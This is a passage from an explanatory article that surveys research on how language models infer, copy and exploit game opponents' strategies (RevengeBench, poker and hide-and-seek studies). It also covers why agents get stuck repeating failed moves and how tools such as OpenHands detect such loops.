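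GPT-5.4 was much better at using information about an opponent than at discovering it. When told what the opponent expected, it chose the best action in 96.3 per cent of 54 decisions, compared with 66.7 per cent without that help. When it had to infer the opponent's expectations from records of earlier rounds, its estimates were less accurate than a constant guess of 50:50.

Asking a model to describe the opponent's strategy and predict how the opponent will move next before choosing its own move had mixed results. Against one of the adaptive opponents, GPT-5.4 scored 9 more points per match as hider but showed no clear improvement as seeker. Qwen2.5-32B, an older model, scored 27 to 32 points lower against the opponent that repeated winning choices. Other parts of the set-up also differed in the Qwen comparison, so the extra questions may not explain the whole drop.

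Xie and colleagues also trained a language model on the game by reinforcement learning. As seeker, it averaged about 38 points per match against the opponent that repeated winning choices, or roughly 44 wins in 50 rounds. It lost about 9 points per match against GPT-5.4, so it had not learned to adapt to every opponent.

An opponent that keeps updating its expectations is harder to predict than one that repeats the same trick, so GPT-5.4's difficulty here does not mean it would have missed MaNa's raids after seeing several of them.

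Poker gives models more time to adapt to each other. *Game Arena* (2026) set up two-player matches to test whether models adapt to an opponent over many hands, and dealt both sides the same cards to reduce the effect of luck. In *Poker Arena*, seven models played 50 sessions of 1,000 hands. Claude Opus 4.6 won the most chips, and memory that lasted between sessions helped some models. Chip totals alone do not show whether a model won by spotting its opponents' habits or by playing better poker in general.

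### What does predictability cost a fixed opponent?

In *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026), each language model had to work out a fixed opponent's strategy from its behaviour. The opponents were 75 programs that language models had written for five games, including poker and the snake game BattleSnake.

The test had five rounds:

1. The model received records of the hidden program playing 20 different opponents.
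2. It could also write up to five opponents of its own to provoke revealing behaviour.
3. It wrote or revised a program meant to make the same choices as the hidden one.

The researchers measured how much closer the copy's actions were to the original's than a simple starting program's were in the same situations. GPT-5 closed 72 per cent of the gap between the starting program and the original on average, while GPT-oss-120b, the weakest of the twelve models, closed 34 per cent.

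The models could often copy a hidden program just by watching it play. GPT-5 did almost as well when it could not write its own test opponents, though DeepSeek v4 Pro benefited more from them. The stronger hidden programs were no harder to copy than the weaker ones, although all of them were among the strongest in a larger pool.

Knowing the strategy also helped models to beat it. Rahmani and colleagues asked five models to write programs that would defeat 20 of the hidden programs in four of the games, leaving out poker. There were three conditions:

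- **Blind:** the model knew only the rules of the game.
- **Recovered:** it also had an imperfect copy of the opponent's program, reconstructed from its behaviour.
- **Full knowledge:** it had the opponent's actual code.

For all five models, the average win rate was lowest in the blind condition, higher with the recovered copy and highest with the actual code. The difference between the blind and actual-code conditions measures how much an opponent gains from knowing exactly how the fixed player will behave. The recovered condition shows that an opponent can get part of that gain from the player's behaviour alone.

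Weaker models gained the most from this knowledge. GPT-5 gained little overall, because it saw the results after each round of 30 games and soon found good counter-strategies without the code. Keeping a fixed strategy secret may therefore give little protection against a strong opponent who can play against it repeatedly.

The researchers used the programs that models had copied most successfully, so the recovered condition probably looks more useful than it would for a typical opponent. But they also told the models to write robust programs instead of fragile exploits, which may have reduced the gains. The hidden programs stayed the same, whereas a language model choosing each move during a game might change its approach.

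### Do language models get stuck in loops?

Smaller and older language models often get stuck in loops. *TIDE* (2026) reports a loop rate of 32 per cent for Qwen3-4B-Instruct in FrozenLake, a game about crossing ice without falling through a hole. Very large models in the DeepSeek and Gemini series had negligible loop rates in all five of the paper's test environments.

*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 on a puzzle. The models failed at a lower level of difficulty when they interacted with the puzzle than when they wrote out a solution in one go. The failures coincided with loops the models could not escape, and on one hard version they reused earlier sequences of moves about 40 per cent of the time.

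Showing a language model its past mistakes can make it more likely to repeat them. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, gave eight small models a failed move in Sokoban, Connect Four or Othello and a message explaining why it failed. Averaged over illegal and losing moves, this made the failed move about four times as likely per token, mostly because the models tended to copy the move's text. The effect did not appear for legal but losing moves, and only four of the eight models showed it clearly.

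Telling the models not to repeat the move made no difference. Deleting the failed attempt led to even more repetition, because a model that always picks its most likely move then receives the same prompt and gives the same answer. Describing the mistake without naming the move removed most of the effect on average.

These models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. But Gumaan also cites XiangqiBench, which tests leading models at Chinese chess. In failed trials, a third of attempted moves were rejected, compared with about a fifteenth in successful ones.

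Noise may sometimes help a model escape a loop. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), a language model tried to open a mechanical puzzle. When its observations contained moderate errors, it repeated fewer sequences and succeeded more often, although the experiment did not establish that the reduced repetition caused the additional successes.

Better notes may not be enough for agents that work on long tasks. *DeLoop* (2026) found that agents kept looping even when summaries of their history were designed to preserve their past actions, and instead trained the agent to break out of loops. It also describes a simpler safeguard in OpenHands, a system for running such agents. OpenHands flags an agent as stuck when the same action produces the same observation four times in a row. That rule would catch a repeated illegal move, but it could miss a retreat-and-return cycle like AlphaStar's, because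 the details of the game change with every raid.
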